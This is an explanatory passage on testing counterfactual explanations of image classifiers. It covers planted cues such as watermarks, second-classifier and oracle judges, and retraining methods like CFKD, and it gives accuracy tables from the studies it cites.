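A planted cue is an irrelevant feature that researchers tie to a class in the training images. A classifier that learns to rely on it is sometimes called a Clever Hans classifier, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading signals from the people around it. Researchers then test whether a counterfactual method changes the cue when applied to such a classifier.

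Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, added a watermark of varying opacity to the lower right corner of CelebA portraits. In the training images, the watermark was fairly opaque for 98% of the smiling people and fairly transparent for 98% of the others. A classifier that used only the watermark would be right on 98% of such images and on half of a balanced set, in which smiles and opaque watermarks are unrelated. Their network got 94.0% on images with the same bias and 51.3% on the balanced set, so it must have relied mostly on the watermark.

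They prepared four other tasks with similar problems, each with 800 training images except the follicle task. A group here is one combination of class and cue, such as smiling people with a transparent watermark.

| Images | What should decide | Misleading cue | Accuracy on images with the same bias | Average over the four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
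| Portraits | Smile | Opacity of the watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Portraits | Blond hair | Gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | Signs of cancer | Colour cast of the hospital's slides | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Ovarian follicles | Layers of cells | Size of the follicle | 89.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

The last two columns come from test images. The cue in the follicle images occurs naturally, since growing follicles tend to be larger. Classifying by size alone would get 82% of the 1,507 images right.

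When Delzer and Bender searched for counterfactuals that turn "not smiling" into "smiling", they got two types of image. In what they call "true" counterfactuals, the person's mouth had changed into a smile. In "false" ones, the face was the same but the watermark had become more opaque.

"False" here means only that the new label is wrong, as with the marked cow. The false counterfactual is still the more informative of the two because it shows the learned behavior that makes the classifier fail on the balanced set.

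We can't judge a method's reliability from one image with a darker watermark. We need to know how often the method changes the cue, and a classifier trained without the cue is a useful comparison. If the method darkens the watermark for both classifiers, it is adding something the generator tends to add. How strongly the classifier relies on the cue also matters. The blond-hair classifier still gets 38.2% right in its worst group, so some of its counterfactuals should change the hair.

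If smiles and opaque watermarks always went together in its training images, a perfect generator would never change one without the other, so the test would be impossible to pass. Real generators appear to do better. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that depends on finding images where only the cue has changed. The method still worked on the squares and the smiles when the cue matched the class in every training image, so its diffusion model must have produced combinations that were absent from those images. It is unclear whether it would do the same for subtler cues.

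The bigger problem with planted cues is that the researchers already know which cue the method should find. Delzer and Bender also tried a rival approach, SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into clusters, each meant to show one way the classifier decides. For several tasks, including both versions of the blond-hair one, they couldn't get usable clusters. For others, they succeeded only after a lot of tuning, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know about the cue could do the same. The same doubt applies to counterfactual methods whose settings someone has adjusted until a known watermark shows up. Planted cues also tend to be visible and easy to name, so success with them doesn't show that a method would reveal the faint patterns that plain classifiers use.

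### Does the change flip another classifier?

If two separately trained classifiers both change their answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" after an image is edited, the most likely reason is that the person in the image is now smiling. Two networks rarely share accidents of training, such as traces of their starting weights. The strength of this argument depends on how often the second classifier would also change its answer when the person in the edited image is still not smiling.

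Elsayed and colleagues tested their attacks on two networks that they had not used to make the images, and the attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, depending on the class and condition. The upside-down patterns changed the answers on fewer than 1.5% of the images. If a real change of class flips a second classifier's answer 90% of the time, a flip is at most 1.6 times as likely after a real change as after one of these attacks, so it is hardly evidence of a real change. The noise that Nakkiran designed to fool a single network fooled a fresh one less than 2% of the time. Compared with that noise, the same flip would favour a real change by about fifty to one.

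A second network is a poor substitute for a person when changes are subtle, because networks share faint features that people mostly ignore. For the small changes that Veerabadran and colleagues tested, a separate network's preferences correlated with people's preferences for the same images at only 0.13 to 0.29, depending on the experiment.

Two classifiers can also share a shortcut. If both learned from the horse photographs with the agency's name, both will classify the marked cow photograph as a horse. Their agreement would then result from the training images and would not be evidence about the animal.

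Disagreement is just as ambiguous. The second classifier may keep its old label because the change was noise that exploits an accident of the first network, or because the first network relies on a shortcut that the second never learned, which an engineer would want to know. One further classifier can't separate these cases, but a few well-chosen judges often can. The table gives the answers to expect, based on the arguments so far.

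| Changed image | New network, same training images | Network trained without the cue | People with enough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise that exploits leftover weights | Old label | Old label | Old label |
| Noise that contains faint class features | Often the new label | Often the new label | Old label |
| Cow with the agency's name | New label | Old label | Old label |
| Smile copy | New label | New label | New label |

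Retraining a network on the same images isn't enough to distinguish the cow marked with the agency's name from a correct flip. A network trained without the cue can't, alone, be used to distinguish that cow from the leftover-weight noise. People change their label only for the copy with the smile, though they can at least point to the agency's name.

Delzer and Bender use the kind of network in the third column. They train an "oracle" on a version of the data in which all four groups are the same size, so the cue no longer predicts the class. They count a counterfactual as true if the oracle gives it the new label and false if the oracle gives it the old one. Using the oracle instead of a human expert lets them check thousands of images automatically.

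In practice, someone with enough unbiased images to train an oracle would probably use them to train the classifier itself. The oracle also doesn't distinguish noise from shortcuts, since it keeps the old label for both. Delzer and Bender rely on their counterfactual method to keep noise out. Any noise that remains could be counted as a "false counterfactual", and a faint feature that also changes the oracle's label would count as a true one. An expert looking at the image would notice that nothing visible had changed.

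### Does retraining on the images change the classifier?

If an image shows what the classifier relies on, training the classifier on that image with the correct label should weaken that reliance. Bender, Delzer and their co-authors used this idea to build counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a method that repeats four steps.

1. For each training image, search for a changed copy that flips the classifier's label.
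2. Ask a teacher, either a person or an oracle, whether the feature that defines the class has changed.
3. If it has not, add the copy to the training set with its original label. An unsmiling face with a newly opaque watermark goes in as "not smiling".
4. Retrain the classifier on the larger set.

Their five image datasets match the five tasks in the table of cues above. For each of the four with adjustable bias, they used 1,000 images and the same 98% link between cue and class. They compared CFKD with other remedies, including DiffAug and RR-ClArC. DiffAug also adds images from the same diffusion model but doesn't aim them at the classifier's weaknesses. RR-ClArC finds the direction inside the network that corresponds to the cue and penalises the network for responding to it, so it needs to know which images contain the cue. The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups.

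| Images | Before | DiffAug | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 54.9% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.3% | 63.1% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | 72.7% | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tissue slides | 55.3% | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | 65.9% | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

DiffAug helped much less, and on three tasks it didn't help at all, so extra generated images alone don't explain the gains. The counterfactuals helped because they changed the features the classifier was using and came with correct labels. As a further control, Bender and colleagues used a teacher that accepted or rejected copies at random, on a version of the squares with a weaker bias. The classifier then did no better than chance, whereas it improved with a human teacher, an oracle or a teacher that checked where the image had changed. This shows that the labels matter, but because the random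 labels were often wrong, it doesn't show that the counterfactuals have to come from this particular classifier. A sharper control would add correctly labelled counterfactuals made for a different classifier.

The counterfactuals changed as hoped after retraining. Before it, they altered the background of the squares, the watermark, the make-up in the blond-hair task and the size of the follicles. After it, they altered the small square, the facial expression, the hair colour and the inner cells. This is good evidence that the images depend on the classifier and do not just show what the generator can easily draw.

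Researchers can also use retraining to compare methods for making counterfactual images. Bender and colleagues kept everything else the same and replaced their own search, which follows a smoothed copy of the classifier, with ACE, DiME and another diffusion method, FastDiME.

| Search method | Squares | Smiling | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 51.1% | 51.4% | 55.3% |
| ACE | 51.1% | 79.4% | 55.3% |
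| DiME | 51.1% | 62.1% | 48.4% |
| FastDiME | 88.1% | 60.6% | 50.8% |
| Smoothed copy | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.7% |

ACE did as well as the smoothed copy on the watermark and achieved nothing on the other two tasks. The watermark covers a small corner, while the squares' background and the slides' colour cast cover most or all of the image. Bender and colleagues say that the older methods are biased towards features that cover few pixels, and that some searches fail to converge or keep producing the same kind of change. Testing ACE only on a planted watermark would therefore have been misleading, because it would have missed the failures on the other two tasks.

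Delzer and Bender report a wider comparison, which includes second versions of four tasks where only one group is rare. CFKD had the highest average accuracy in six of nine cases. But on the second version of the tissue slides, it left the average at 75.4% and lowered the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%. Despite its title, this study is not an independent replication, since Delzer and Bender both worked on the earlier paper. The five CFKD scores on the shared tasks are identical to the decimal in both papers, so they are probably from the same runs. The starting score for the follicles is higher in this study, at 72.5% rather than 65.9%, so the gain is smaller.

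The gains also shrink when the starting model is better. On the tissue slides, CFKD improved a network trained from scratch by 23.4 points. Classifiers built on UNI, a large pretrained model for pathology images, gained only 2.7 points when the whole model was trained further and 4.6 points when only the final layer was trained. The smaller gains may mean that the counterfactuals revealed fewer shortcuts, or that a few hundred new images can't change such a large model much. A failed retraining test doesn't show which explanation is correct.

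A successful retraining test shows that the changed images expose something the classifier depends on, but not whether a person can learn anything from looking at them. Adversarial training also retrains the classifier on changed images with their original labels, and it works even when the changes are noise that nobody can interpret.

Altmeyer and colleagues use retraining for a different purpose. Their counterfactual training doesn't correct one known shortcut but tries to produce a classifier whose counterfactuals look like real members of the new class. The counterfactuals that the search finds during training enter the loss through this term:

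*E(x⁺, y⁺) − E(x′, y⁺)*

Here *y⁺* is the target class, *x⁺* is a real example of it, and *x′* is the counterfactual. The energy *E* is the negative of the classifier's score for that class. Reducing this term lowers the energy of the real example and raises that of the counterfactual, so that unrealistic inputs no longer get a high score. A separate term covers the intermediate results that serve as adversarial examples.

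In the toy classifier with one useful pixel and 10,000 idle ones, let the score for class B be the negative of the score for class A. The closest counterfactual for a class A image lowers pixel 1 from 1 to 0.99 and each idle pixel from 0 to −0.001, while a real class B image has −1 in pixel 1 and 0 in the idle pixels. One update using only the energy term, with a step size of 1, raises the weight of pixel 1 from 1 to 2.99 and lowers each idle weight from 0.1 to 0.099. The smallest change that flips the class grows from 0.0995 to 0.29, and a larger share of it is in pixel 1.

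Four of the nine datasets consist of artificial points with two classes, four are tables of census, housing or credit data, and the only images are the MNIST digits. Altmeyer and colleagues compared small networks given counterfactual training with conventionally trained ones. Counterfactual training reduced the distance between counterfactuals and real examples of the target class by 15.6% on average over the nine datasets, but by only 6.4% on MNIST. A second measure of realism gave no usable result for the digits, because the change of −70% had a standard error of 218 points. In the examples shown, the digits look recognisable after counterfactual training and much less so before.

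Altmeyer and colleagues also marked some features as unchangeable, such as age in the tabular data and the top five and bottom five rows of pixels in MNIST. The classifier's typical sensitivity to those rows fell by half, from 0.35 to 0.17, but the distance to another label without changing them grew by 35%. They explain that small adversarial changes could flip the conventional network's label, and that their training removes this weakness. We should expect a larger distance when noise no longer works, so a test that gives smaller changes a better score would count this improvement as a failure.

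They compared three ways of searching for counterfactuals during training, and the one that stays closest to what the classifier itself has learned gave the best results. REVISE, which searches the codes of a separate generator, usually improved realism less and sometimes made it worse. They argue that a model can't learn much from explanations that depend largely on the quality of another model. This fits the worry that a generator hides the classifier's mistakes. However, their detailed comparison of settings covered only the artificial datasets, and CFKD succeeded with a diffusion model.

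Retraining is the most demanding of these tests because it requires access to the classifier's weights and training data. An outside auditor or customer would have to rely on an engineer at the company to retrain a copy, check whether the suspected behavior weakens, and report the result as evidence about the original.
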